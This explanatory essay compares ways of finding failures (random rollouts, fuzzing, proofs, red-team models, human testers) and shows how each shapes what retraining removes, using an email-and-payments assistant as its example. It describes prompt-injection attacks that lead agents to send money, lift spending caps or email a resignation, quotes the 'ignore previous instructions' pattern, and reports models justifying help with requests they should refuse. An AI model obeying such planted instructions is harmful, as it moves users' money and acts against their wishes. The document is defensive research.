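# How the search method used to find failures determines which failures training removes

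## What are failures, and how are they found and trained away?

In software engineering, a failure is an output or action that violates a program's specification or its developer's intention. Developers make programs safer by looking for failures and then changing the program to prevent them. Companies that build AI systems do much the same, but they often retrain a model instead of editing code. To find failures, testers can replay ordinary use, generate millions of strange inputs, attempt a mathematical proof, use another AI model to attack the system, or pay people to attack it. Each method finds some failures more easily than others, so the choice of method may determine which failures the developer removes and which ones users encounter later.

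A realistic example is an assistant, built on a language model, that reads a user's email and can send money from the user's account. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists sending money among the things an attacker might make the company's browser agent do. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten frontier models, and nine of them bypassed their users' policies and lifted spending caps.

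### Failures and failure regions

The assistant's specification might be to pay only the amount the user asked to pay, only to the payee the user named, and never because of a request in an email. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) formally defines a specification as a set of permitted input-output pairs. A program fails on an input when the pair it produces is not in the set. For the assistant, an input is everything it has to work from: the inbox, the request and the account balance.

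Suppose it has two weaknesses. It reads "1.500" on a German invoice as one and a half euros instead of fifteen hundred. It also obeys emails that falsely state that the user's request is already complete and then give a new one. Such an email is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the system reads.

Thousands of invoices trigger the misreading, and correcting one line of code would prevent all of these failures. A set of inputs whose failures a single fix would remove is called a failure region. Frankl and colleagues prefer this term to "fault" because the same failure can be fixed in more than one way. Two programmers who see the same bad payment may change different lines, and their changes may prevent failures on different sets of invoices, so the region depends on the fix as well as on the program.

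The deployment distribution, which software engineers call the operational profile, is how often each input occurs in real use. The failure rate of a region, q, is the chance that one input from real use falls in it. If one email in 10,000 carries such an invoice, q is 0.0001, and an assistant that handles 10,000 emails has about a 63% chance of making the mistake at least once. The detection rate, d, is the chance that one test chosen by a given search method falls in the region. For a tester in Berlin with a folder of invoices, d might be one half. Regions with a high q and a tiny d are worrying because users run into failures that tests miss.

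The failure rate leaves out severity, as Frankl and colleagues acknowledge, so emptying an account counts the same as underpaying a bill. The rate also changes when there is an adversary, because a thief who finds a working injection will send it to everyone, which raises its q.

Something must also decide whether a test has failed. Testers call this the oracle, and it may be an assertion in the code, a classifier, a grader model or a person. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) gives the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns "false", and an oracle can confirm this only if it has the rule about century years from a source other than the function. For the assistant, a script can easily compare the bank ledger with the user's instructions. Whether a reply to a landlord revealed too much about the user's finances is a matter of opinion,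 and *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) points out that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's.

Oracles can be wrong, too. *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an operating system that AI wrote, records 12 defects in the oracles. One test kept passing despite a broken multiplication instruction, because it wrote and read its arrays with the same wrong formula. AI judges can also disagree widely, so a count of failures depends on the oracle used. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, had five frontier models judge 6,840 apparent jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training). One judge rated 66.5% of them harmful and another 20.0%.

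### Five search methods

A random rollout is a run of the system on inputs from its ordinary distribution, with no attempt to provoke failure. Testers would sample a few thousand realistic inboxes and requests and watch what the assistant did. They need a sample that represents real use, and an oracle efficient enough to check every run, since nearly all will be fine. Earlier results don't affect which inputs are drawn next. Testing stops when the budget runs out or the observed failure rate falls below a set limit. Frankl and colleagues call this operational testing and stress that it also yields a defensible estimate of reliability, which tests aimed at finding bugs do not.

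Fuzzing replaces the sample with a generator. A fuzzer takes a few valid emails, changes them by flipping characters, splicing attachments, or stretching an amount to 400 digits, and rapidly runs the program on the results. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reached, and keep any input that reached new code for further mutation. This requires access to the program's source code or compiled form. The usual oracle is crude and detects only crashes and failed assertions (conditions the programmer wrote down as always true). The run ends when time is up or when the fuzzer stops reaching new code. Fuzzing suits the assistant's email parser better than the language model inside it, because the model runs much the same arithmetic on quite different emails, so code coverage does little to distinguish them.

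A formal verifier takes a property written in logic and a description of the program, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in a stated set, rather than testing a sample of inputs. It stops when it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time. Most of the human labour goes into writing the property. "No payment above €1,000 leaves without a confirmation click" is easy to state, and a verifier could plausibly prove it of the payment code, but "The assistant does what the user meant" is hard to express in logic. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that such proofs do not currently scale to large models and assume that deployment will match the test conditions.

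Security teams call the people who play the attacker a red team, and a red-team model is one that developers have prompted or trained to play the attacker. It needs a goal ("get the assistant to send $500 to this account"), permission to query the target, and a grader. It chooses each attack based on the results of earlier ones. In tree of attacks with pruning, a widely used procedure, an attacker model rewrites each promising email in several ways, while a judge model scores the target's responses and discards the weak branches. Other attackers are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards each success and makes the attacker more likely to repeat what worked. The search ends when an attack succeeds or the attacker runs out of queries. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) allowed about 250 attempts per task.

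Human testers need pay and time but no special access, since they can attack through the same interface customers use. They choose the next test by hunch, from experience with other products, or because they heard that something worked recently. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff at Sangfor Technologies, a security company in Shenzhen, collect new attack techniques from customer feedback, internal exercises, recent papers and security forums. A person can also act as the oracle and notice a harm that nobody had thought to write down. Testing stops when the contract or competition ends. Bengio and colleagues cite one crowd-sourced effort that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks.

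### The find-and-fix loop

A tester reports that the assistant paid €1.50 on a €1,500 invoice. A programmer turns the report into an automatic test, confirms that it fails on the current code, and traces the error to a line that treats every full stop as a decimal point. The programmer changes the line and runs the new test along with all the old ones. If they all pass, the programmer ships the patch and keeps the new test in the suite. Frankl and colleagues count a change as a fix only if it removes the failures in question and introduces none. A fix can still cover less than it could have. For example, a programmer who only makes an exception for German invoices leaves the same error in Italian ones.

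The injection weakness has no such line, because the behaviour comes from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. One remedy is to use reinforcement learning to train the agent (the defender) against an attacker model that learns at the same time. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *GPT-Red*. Each round begins with a task for the defender, such as summarising an inbox; a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of one email; and a harmful goal. The attacker drafts text, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that no real outsider could carry out, and these get no reward. The text then goes into the email, and the defender carries on with its task. The attacker is rewarded if the harmful goal comes about, and the defender is rewarded if it resists and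 finishes the user's task. Training adjusts both models based on these rewards.

Attack success fell each time the defenders learned to resist a trick and rose again when the attacker found another. Early attacks essentially told the defender to "ignore previous instructions", while later ones used fake text written to look like the defender's own reasoning.

Other developers collect the attacks first and train afterwards. He and colleagues write this version out formally. An attacker runs against a frozen agent, and every injection that works goes into a training set. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer records what the agent did when the inbox was clean, puts the malicious email back, and trains the agent to take the same actions anyway. The quantity to minimise, averaged over the training set, is

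L = −Σ log π(aₜ | H′ₜ),

where aₜ is the clean action at step t, H′ₜ is the contaminated history before it, and π is the probability the agent gives to that action. In reinforcement learning the agent acts for itself on the contaminated task and receives

r = U × (1 − A),

where U is 1 if it completed the user's task and A is 1 if it carried out the attacker's. An agent that refuses to do anything scores zero, the same as one that obeys the thief.

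Production systems go through this loop. An automated attacker at OpenAI planted an email that made the Atlas browser agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive, when the user had only wanted an out-of-office reply. OpenAI used that exploit to harden the system, and its automated attack programme led to a newly trained agent for all Atlas users. Sangfor retrains a small classifier that screens messages for the main model, and Ming and colleagues report that it takes 16 to 24 hours to go from a new threat to an updated version. This process is called adversarial training, and Bengio and colleagues describe its use on state-of-the-art models as almost universal. They also note that developers need specific examples of a failure to train against it, and those examples have to come from a search.

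### Why training differs from patching

A programmer can usually say which inputs a software patch will affect. Training adjusts a network's weights to make good responses more likely on a set of examples, and its effect on other inputs depends on how similarly the network processes them. No one specifies in advance which of those inputs will be fixed, so the developer has to test again to find out where the model still fails.

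Training may remove only failures that closely resemble the ones the search found. An assistant that trains on thousands of emails claiming "task complete" may learn to distrust only that claim. One study compared two red-team methods on a small open model, Qwen3-4B. PISmith collected 7,132 successful injections, and RL-Hammer collected 4,282. After reinforcement learning on the larger set, the strongest of three unfamiliar attacks still succeeded on 47.5% of 40 test tasks, against 27.5% after training on the smaller set. Forty tasks is a small sample, and the larger set gave better results in one of the study's four comparisons. Still, the extra attacks did not reliably improve safety, probably because they reworded the same few strategies. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a behaviour may similarly survive unlearning, which is training meant to delete it, and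 reappear when someone paraphrases the request.

Training can also remove failures that nobody found. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and held out the stronger half for testing, along with whole datasets and the entire field of agentic coding. Average resistance on this unseen material rose above 50%, and as high as 89%. Developers try to encourage this generalization. For a new jailbreak style, Sangfor's system starts from at least 30 examples, derives rewriting rules from them, and applies the rules to requests across ten categories of harm. This produces about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmless so that the classifier does not simply learn to block the style.

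Fixing a failure without adding others is hard. An assistant that never pays anyone is safe from thieves, but it also fails when its user asks it to make a legitimate payment. In He and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.21% of ordinary tasks before adversarial training and 15.46% after fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's injections.

Old failures can also come back. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that after harmless training in reasoning, models generated justifications for helping with requests they often recognized they should refuse, though a little safety data was enough to restore the refusals. In Franco's tests, the same two families of attack succeeded on 2.72% of attempts against Anthropic's Fable 5 and 8.19% against its successor, Fable 5.1. Franco used a different attacker model against the newer version, so the gap may not be entirely due to changes in Fable. Programmers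 can check for returning bugs by rerunning old tests, which usually give the same result every time. A language model's outputs vary from run to run, so passing a test once is weak evidence that a failure is still fixed.

### The question

Two teams start with the same system, budget and training procedure. One searches for failures with human testers and the other with a red-team model, and each trains its copy of the system on the failures it finds. Do the two resulting systems fail in different places, and at different rates, once people use them?

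If two teams using different search methods found the same failures, the choice of method would be a matter of cost. Whether they do depends on coverage bias, a search method's tendency to reach some failure regions much more often than others. Researchers can measure this bias by comparing what different methods find in the same system.

The answer could also be no because training generalises well beyond what either team found. An assistant that trains on forged "task complete" messages might learn not to follow orders in emails, and then resist every kind of injection. Checking this requires a cross-method test, in which developers train on failures from one search method and test with failures from another. GPT-5.6's resistance to the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks does not provide such a test, because GPT-Red wrote both halves. Wallace and colleagues come closer with a set of injections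 that people wrote for a 2025 competition. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them except one that the grader had scored wrongly. But those people were attacking older models and could not revise their emails after seeing how GPT-5.6 responded.

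## How does the way tests are chosen decide which failures remain after fixing?

Suppose each team removes every failure region it finds and changes nothing else about the system. The remaining failures are then those in regions the team missed, and a short calculation gives their expected rate. Frankl and colleagues did this calculation for ordinary software, comparing operational testing (random rollouts) with "debug testing", in which testers look for inputs they expect to cause failures. Fuzzing and red-teaming, whether by people or by models, are debug testing in this sense.

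### The expected failure rate after testing

Start with a single failure region, such as the misread German invoices. One test misses it with probability 1 − d, so T independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − d)ᵀ. If any test hits the region, the programmer fixes it and its failure rate drops to zero. Otherwise the rate stays at q. The expected failure rate after testing is therefore q(1 − d)ᵀ. A program with several separate regions fails at the sum of their rates, which gives

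E = Σ qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)ᵀ,

where E is the program's expected failure rate after T tests and the resulting fixes, and i runs over the regions.

Random rollouts imitate real use, so their dᵢ equals qᵢ. They tend to find the regions users would run into most often, and the tester needs no theory about where those regions are. For other search methods, dᵢ can be anything. If there is only one region and each test takes the same resources, another method does better than rollouts whenever d is greater than q. If one red-team attack takes as many resources as 20 rollouts, d has to be more than about 20 times q before the attack is worth running.

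When a program has many failure regions, one testing method can find far more failures than another and still leave a worse program. Suppose a program has 100 failure regions. Users hit one region once in 100 runs and each of the others once in a million. Each red-team test has a 0.001 chance of hitting any given region. The red team's tests fail about ten times as often as random rollouts do, and after 500 tests it has found about 39 regions, while rollouts have found about one. But the red team has probably missed the region users hit most often. Fixing the regions it found leaves an expected failure rate of 0.0061, against 0.00016 for rollouts. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare", in which "debugging goes on and on with apparent success" and does no good.

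Which method leaves the lower failure rate also depends on the number of tests. In another of their examples, a program has 20 failure regions, one with a failure rate of 0.001 and 19 with rates of 0.0001. A debug tester sorts the inputs into 20 groups with one region in each, and tests every group equally often. A test in the first group hits its region with probability 0.05, but the other regions are subtle, and a test in one of their groups hits its region with probability 0.00001. After 400 tests, debug testing has the lower expected failure rate, 0.00226 against 0.00250 for rollouts, even though rollouts are slightly more likely to have revealed at least one failure (0.69 against 0.64). At about 1,318 tests, both methods reach 0.00193. After 10,000 tests, rollouts have reduced the rate to 0.0007, with about seven of the small regions left. Debug testing is still at 0.0019, because it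 found the large region early and has found almost nothing since.

Frankl and colleagues also asked how a tester should divide a fixed total detection rate among the regions. A tester who can run only one test should assign all of it to the region with the highest failure rate. A tester who can run more should assign some of it to regions with lower failure rates, and as the number of tests grows without limit, the best division approaches equal shares.

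E is an average over many imaginary rounds of testing, but a developer ships one system, and the average can hide how likely that system is to meet a target failure rate. For example, a program might have one failure region at 0.01 and five at 0.001, with a target failure rate of 0.01 or less and a budget of six tests. To reach the target, the tester must find either the big region or all five small ones. A debug tester who runs one test on each region, with an even chance of hitting each small one and a 1% chance of hitting the big one, is 97% likely to find something. Rollouts find something only 9% of the time, but they reach the target 5.8% of the time, compared with 4.1% for the debug tester.

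Pizza and Strigini (1998), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, extended the model to a population of programs, since testers don't know in advance which mistakes a program contains. In their main example, a program may contain any of ten large failure regions, each with probability 0.1, and any of 20 small ones, each with probability 0.9. Debug testing detects every region at the same rate. After 16,384 tests, debug testing and operational testing deliver the same average failure rate, but 10.5% of the debug-tested programs still contain a large region, compared with practically none of the operationally tested ones. After twice as many tests, the average failure rate with debug testing is less than a sixth of that with operational testing, but 1.2% of the debug-tested programs still contain a large region. A company that cares mostly about avoiding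 a disaster might reasonably prefer operational testing despite its worse average.

### Three regions and 1,000 tests

The email assistant can illustrate how this works for two search methods. Let it have three failure regions, with invented rates:

- Region 1 is misread invoices. Users hit it once in 100 runs, so a random rollout finds it with probability 0.01. A red-team model is mostly interested in theft and hits it with probability 0.001.
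- Region 2 is obedience to a certain injection. Hardly anyone sends such emails yet, so q and the detection rate of rollouts are both 0.00001. The red-team model hits the region with probability 0.05.
- Region 3 is replies that reveal too much about the user's finances. It has a failure rate of 0.001, but neither team's oracle recognises these replies as failures. Its detection rate is effectively zero for both methods, however many tests land in it.

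The developer can afford 1,000 tests. The table gives the expected number of failures per million uses after testing and perfect fixes.

| Tests | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Total | Total after attackers arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 11,010 | 21,000 |
| 1,000 random rollouts | 0.4 | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 10,901 |
| 1,000 red-team attacks | 3,677 | 0 | 1,000 | 4,677 | 4,677 |
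| 500 of each | 40 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,040 | 1,040 |

Before release, using rollouts alone works best by a small margin. Using the red-team model fixes the failure caused by an injection that almost nobody was sending, and has a 37% chance of missing the invoice failure.

In the last column, thieves learn of the injection after release and send it widely, which raises the failure rate of region 2 to 0.01. The detection rates don't change, because testing is already over. The system tested only with rollouts now fails more than ten times as often as the one tested both ways. A new batch of rollouts, sampled from the new traffic, would easily find the injection, but only after some users had lost money.

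A split of 800 rollouts and 200 attacks works better than an even one. Regions 1 and 2 together would cause about 3 failures per million after the attackers arrive, instead of 40, because 200 attacks are plenty to find region 2. A real developer can't work out the ideal split this way, since the calculation needs the failure rates of regions that nobody has found yet. No split reduces the failures from region 3, which causes nearly all the failures that remain in the system with both kinds of test.

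### Repeating one method and combining two

The mixture held up because each method was good at finding what the other missed. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, worked out when this happens in general. They describe each method by a difficulty function, which gives the probability that one application of the method, such as a batch of tests, misses a particular fault (in effect, a failure region). For a batch of T independent tests, the difficulty of region i is (1 − dᵢ)ᵀ, as in the earlier formula.

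Suppose method A misses half of all faults with probability 0.1 and the other half with probability 0.9. On average it misses a fault half the time. One might expect two applications to miss a quarter of the faults, as two coin tosses both come up tails a quarter of the time. But a fault that escaped the first application is probably one of the hard ones, and will probably escape again. Two applications in fact miss (0.1² + 0.9²)/2 = 41% of the faults. If a(i) is the difficulty of fault i for method A, then

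mean(a²) = mean(a)² + var(a).

The variance is never negative, so repeating a method never finds more faults than independence predicts. It finds fewer whenever some faults are harder to find than others, as is surely the case for any real method. Ten applications of method A would miss 17% of the faults, whereas independence predicts 0.1%.

Now let method B find easy what A finds hard, and the reverse. One application of each misses any given fault with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. With b(i) as the difficulty of fault i for method B,

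mean(ab) = mean(a) × mean(b) + cov(a, b).

The covariance is −0.16 in this example, so the pair does better than two independent methods would. Five applications of each would miss about six faults in a million. A shared blind spot raises the covariance and makes the pair do worse. Region 3 is one, with a difficulty of 1 for both rollouts and the red-team model.

Littlewood and colleagues also proved that if using A twice is exactly as effective as using B twice, then using each once is at least as good as using either one twice. Under similar conditions with more than two methods, the best plan is to spread the effort as evenly as possible. These conditions are strict. If A is much better than B, using A twice can beat using each once, even when the covariance is negative.

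The test of this idea used data from an earlier experiment with railway-signalling software. Psychologists recruited 88 computer science students and trained half to check code by reading it and half to test it by running it. The students then looked for faults in two simulated signalling programs. The experimenters had planted eight faults in each program, taken from ones they had seen at signalling contractors. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained.

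The two groups often missed different faults. In Program 2, 94% of testers but only 15% of checkers missed one fault, while 81% of checkers but only 28% of testers missed another. The table shows the average share of faults that would go undetected.

| Who looks for faults | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
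| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The covariance was slightly positive in Program 1 and clearly negative in Program 2. A pair of one checker and one tester did best in both programs, even though checkers were better than testers on average.

Nobody in the experiment worked in pairs, so Littlewood and colleagues multiplied the miss rates of individuals, assuming that two people who look for the same fault succeed or fail independently. They also counted every fault equally, so a pair that finds more faults might still miss the one that causes most of the failures. Their model can weight faults by failure rate, but the experiment had no data on those rates.

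The best combination also depends on which kinds of fault a program has. Checkers missed 70% of the faults that involved labels for train routes, and testers missed 29%. Of the other faults, checkers missed 33% and testers 55%. Only a quarter of the planted faults involved route labels. If half had, two testers would have missed an estimated 19.2% of the faults, and a tester and a checker 19.4%, despite the negative covariance between testers' and checkers' miss rates. The estimate favors the two testers because it treats all faults of one kind as equally hard.

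### Where the assumptions fail

Both models assume a perfect oracle. If an oracle recognises only some of the failures in a region, the detection rate falls in proportion, and in region 3 it fell to zero. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, concluded that with an imperfect oracle or imperfect fixes, they could only place the tested program's reliability between its level before testing and the level it would reach after perfect testing. The lower bound holds only if no fix introduces new failures.

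The models also assume that failure regions don't overlap. Pizza and Strigini say that this isn't true in practice, but think it a fair approximation when a program has only a few small regions. The approximation may suit a railway signal better than a language model. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) describe successful prompt injections as lying in regions, one for each technique, which overlap where an attacker combines techniques. They say that how to define these regions is an open problem. When regions overlap, Σ qᵢ gives the wrong total because it counts the shared inputs twice. Overlap also complicates fixing, since an email that both forges a message from the user and claims that the task is complete may keep working until the developer has dealt with both tricks.

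The assumption that detection rates stay constant from one test to the next is reasonable for random rollouts but not for a fuzzer or a red-team model. These tend to return to regions where they have succeeded, so their detection rates rise there and fall elsewhere. In early experiments with a single defender, Wallace and colleagues found that their attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Training the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses made its attacks more varied.

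Frankl and colleagues also assume that everyone who sees a given failure makes the same fix. They admit this is unrealistic, because the way testers choose a test affects their guess about what went wrong. A tester who finds a failure while working through German invoices is more likely to fix it only for German invoices than someone who finds the same failure in a random sample of all users' email. The search method can therefore affect what a fix removes even when two methods find the same failure.

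Finally, security patches often remove only part of a failure region, whereas both models assume that a fix removes all of it. *P2Patch* (2026) set an AI agent to attack repairs that already blocked the original attack, and the agent found a way around the repair in about 41% of runs. In four runs, it was still finding new bypasses when the budget ran out. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reports a similar problem in contests between attacking and defending AI agents. After the defender had stopped the original exploit, at least one other tested exploit still worked in 92 of 524 test intervals. The intervals came from continuing sessions, so they aren't independent trials. Both figures measure how often some attack still worked after a fix, but not how much of the failure region remained.

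### Adding imperfect training to the model

Training often removes only part of a failure region, and the published models have no term for this. The terms r and s below are additions to those models. As before, any number that doesn't come from a named experiment is invented.

Let rᵢ be the share of region i's failure rate that survives training after the search has found the region. A perfect fix has r = 0, and training that accomplishes nothing has r = 1. The expected failure rate becomes

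E = Σ qᵢ[(1 − dᵢ)ᵀ + rᵢ(1 − (1 − dᵢ)ᵀ)].

The first term in the brackets is the probability that the search misses the region. The second is the probability that the search finds it, multiplied by the share that survives. As the number of tests grows, E approaches Σ rᵢqᵢ for all regions that the search can detect. More searching can't lower the rate below that unless the developer tests the trained model and trains it again.

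The term only makes sense if someone defines the region before training, for example as all emails that falsely claim the user's task is complete. Under Frankl and colleagues' definition, a fix removes every failure in its region, so any similar failures that remain belong to another region.

If r is 0.2 for regions 1 and 2, the system that had 500 tests of each kind has 5,032 expected failures per million uses after the attackers arrive, instead of 1,040. Doubling the number of tests would prevent about 32 of these failures, while halving r would prevent about 2,000. A developer in this position should work on the training or search again in the regions already found.

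Training can also change regions that the search missed. Let sᵢ be the failure rate of a missed region after training, divided by its rate before. If training has no effect on the region, s = 1, which is what the original model assumes. Below 1, the training has helped with failures nobody found, and above 1 it has made them worse. The failure rate after training is then

Σ rᵢqᵢ over the regions found + Σ sᵢqᵢ over the regions missed.

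The value of s for a missed region depends on which other regions the search found and what training taught the model to do about them. It can't be calculated from failure rates and detection rates. Experiments have produced values above and below 1. GPT-5.6 showed resistance to attacks, datasets and a whole field of work held out of its training, which suggests that s can be well below 1, at least when the training attacks are numerous and varied.

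He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, got mixed results from a narrower set of training attacks. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on injections from fixed templates and from the red-team method RL-Hammer, whose attacks clustered around two templates. Across unseen attacks with fixed wording, the average success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6% of attacked cases, so s was about 0.6. But for one unseen family of attacks, the success rate rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, so s was about 1.2. A new attacker that could adapt to the trained model succeeded in 40.0% of 40 cases, down from 57.5% before training.

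He and colleagues then added reasoning to the training examples, so that the model learned to check whether each action followed from the user's request. Success on the unseen fixed attacks fell to 4.19%, or s of about 0.13, and the adaptive attacker's success fell to 27.5%. The search method hadn't changed, but teaching the model to handle the attacks differently made a large difference to how well the training generalized.

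Spillover can also be harmful in production models. Damianakis and Psounis describe a case that Anthropic documented in its own work. Training a model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions hidden in text a user had pasted in. Damianakis and Psounis argue that a red team's successful attacks determine what a defender can learn, and that if the search is rewarded only for success, the defender will keep learning the same few things.

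How much the search method matters therefore depends heavily on s. In the three-region example, assuming perfect fixes and no spillover, the team that used only rollouts has 6,224 more failures per million uses after the attackers arrive than the team that used only the red-team model. If training on either of the first two regions also removed 90% of the failures in the other (s = 0.1), the difference would shrink to 622.

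## Do different testing methods find different faults in ordinary software?

The railway-signalling experiment used faults that the experimenters had planted. In *Finding Faults*, Ciupa, Meyer and colleagues (2008) looked mostly at faults that programmers had made by accident in a library that professionals used. They compared the faults found by an automatic testing tool with those reported by users and, in a smaller comparison, with those found by student testers.

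### Random tests, users and students

The library was EiffelBase, which most programs in the language Eiffel rely on. Eiffel programmers can write a contract into their code, made up of preconditions, which must hold when someone calls a routine; postconditions, which must hold when the routine returns; and invariants, which every valid object must satisfy. For example, a bank account's deposit routine might have the precondition that the amount is positive and the postcondition that the balance has risen by that amount.

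The tool, AutoTest, calls routines with randomly generated objects and also tries extreme values, such as the largest possible integer. It reports a fault if a call meets the precondition but then breaks another part of a contract or raises an error. It is much like a fuzzer, but with a better oracle than the usual crash detector.

AutoTest found 165 faults in 39 of the library's classes (units of code, such as the one for lists). Of these faults, 103 (62%) were in the contracts. For example, a deposit routine might work only for positive amounts while its contract allows negative ones. Users had submitted 28 valid bug reports on the same version of the library over almost three years, and 18 of these (64%) concerned the code itself.

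Ciupa and colleagues then ran AutoTest on only the classes that users had complained about, in ten three-minute sessions per class. It found 268 faults, but these included only four of the 25 user-reported faults that it could process (three of the seven contract faults and one of the 18 code faults). The total of 268 is probably too high, because 183 came from three classes that handle files and directories. The failures there involved operating-system signals and input/output errors, and the researchers consider it debatable whether these are software faults. Without those 183, AutoTest's total would be 85, and it would still have missed 21 of the users' 25 faults.

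In the contest, 13 computer science students had two hours to test three classes. Two were short and contained deliberate faults, and the third was a 2,444-line class adapted from EiffelBase. Together the students found 14 faults, but the average student found only about four. AutoTest, with 90 minutes per class, found nine of the 14 and two that the students missed. It missed the three faults that the most students found. One was an infinite loop, which nine students caught. The other two involved a null reference (a missing object) and an extreme integer, both kinds of fault that AutoTest is usually good at finding.

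Ciupa and colleagues acknowledge that their samples are small. The testers were students, one person sorted all the faults into categories, and users probably reported only the faults they thought important. Nobody compared the students directly with the users.

### Gaps of input and gaps of oracle

A testing method can miss a failure region because it never runs an input from that region (an input gap), or because it runs one but doesn't detect the failure (an oracle gap).

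AutoTest's oracle, the rule it uses to decide whether a call has failed, could not identify the infinite loop as a fault. When a call runs for too long, AutoTest stops it and records a "bad response" for a person to inspect, instead of a failure. It could therefore have hit the loop repeatedly without reporting a fault. Treating every time-out as a failure would close this gap but also raise false alarms about slow routines that work correctly.

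The table gives the kinds of fault where AutoTest and the users differed most clearly, with the likeliest reason for each difference.

| Kind of fault | AutoTest (165 faults) | Users (28 faults) | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract mishandles null or extreme values | 49 | 0 | Users' inputs, or what they bother to report |
| Routine depends on another faulty routine | 54 | 0 | Counting |
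| Code leaves out a case | 4 | 7 | AutoTest's inputs |
| Constructor wrongly available as an ordinary routine | 0 | 2 | AutoTest's inputs |
| Infinite loop | 0 | 4 | AutoTest's oracle |
| Missing postcondition | 0 | 3 | AutoTest's oracle |
| Precondition too strict | 0 | 2 | AutoTest's oracle |
| Operator does the wrong thing | 0 | 1 | AutoTest's oracle |

Ten of the 28 user reports are in the last four rows, where AutoTest's oracle can detect almost nothing. If a postcondition is missing, the oracle has no violation to detect. If a precondition is too strict, AutoTest discards calls that ought to work as invalid. By contrast, the oracle can recognise misused constructors, since AutoTest caught a fault of this kind in the student contest. It probably missed them in the library because it never made the right call.

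AutoTest's count includes the 54 dependent faults because it reports every routine that fails because it calls a faulty one, while users reported only the faulty routine. Without the dependent faults, 86% of AutoTest's faults would be in contracts, and the contrast with users would be even greater.

*What Good Are Strong Specifications?* (Polikarpova, Furia and colleagues, 2012) isolated the effect of the oracle by running AutoTest on two versions of 21 EiffelBase classes. The code was identical, but one version had the original contracts and the other had much more complete ones. AutoTest ran on both for the same amount of time with the same random seeds.

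One original contract, for a routine that inserts one list into another, checked the length of the result but not the order of its elements. Inserting "un" at the front of "fold" produced "funold", which satisfied the contract. The stronger contract specified the whole expected sequence, and AutoTest caught the error.

AutoTest found 48 real faults with the original contracts and 103 with the stronger ones, including 41 found with both. The original contracts could not have revealed any of the 62 faults found only with the stronger ones. The library's developers accepted 107 of the 110 distinct faults as bugs to fix. Strengthening the contracts took work and raised the ratio of specification to code from 0.2 to 0.46.

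### Readers, pattern checkers and compiler bugs

People who read code also find different faults from people who run it. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students look for 34 faults in four small programs. They used code reading, functional testing (which takes its inputs from the specification) and structural testing (which aims to run every statement). The professionals found the most faults by code reading, even though they were more used to functional testing and the programs had no comments. The students' results were less clear, and in one group the techniques did equally well. Code reading found more interface faults, which are faults in how parts of a program pass data to each other. Functional testing found more control faults, where the program takes the wrong branch.

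Static bug detectors are programs that read code and flag whatever matches a known pattern of error. *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (Habib and Pradel, 2018) tested three of them on 594 known bugs from 15 Java projects. The detectors missed over 95% of the bugs, and each mostly found different bugs from the others. *Neural Bug Finding* (2019), by the same researchers, explains that each pattern needs its own detector, which an expert has to build by hand. Since these tools can examine every line, they miss bugs mostly because their oracle, the set of patterns they treat as errors, is incomplete. Making the oracle less strict can produce many more warnings. In *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (2019), SpotBugs, one of the three detectors, located about 12% of a large set of small bugs when set to report everything, but it also gave more than 200 million warnings.

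A testing method could find many new faults that users would never encounter. Critics often suspect this of compiler fuzzers, which test compilers on strange, machine-made programs. Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*, examined 45 bugs that had made the Clang/LLVM compiler silently produce wrong code. Fuzzers had found 27 of them, and users had found ten while compiling their own programs. The other eight came from work with Alive, a formal verifier for small compiler optimisations.

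For each bug, the researchers compiled 309 Debian Linux packages with the compiler versions from just before and just after the fix. They compared the resulting programs and ran the packages' own tests where the programs differed.

| | Fuzzers | Users | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs studied | 27 | 10 | 8 |
| Bugs that changed at least one compiled package | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of package builds that changed | 6% | 2% | 7% |
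| Test failures in the 309 packages | 1 | 1 | 0 |

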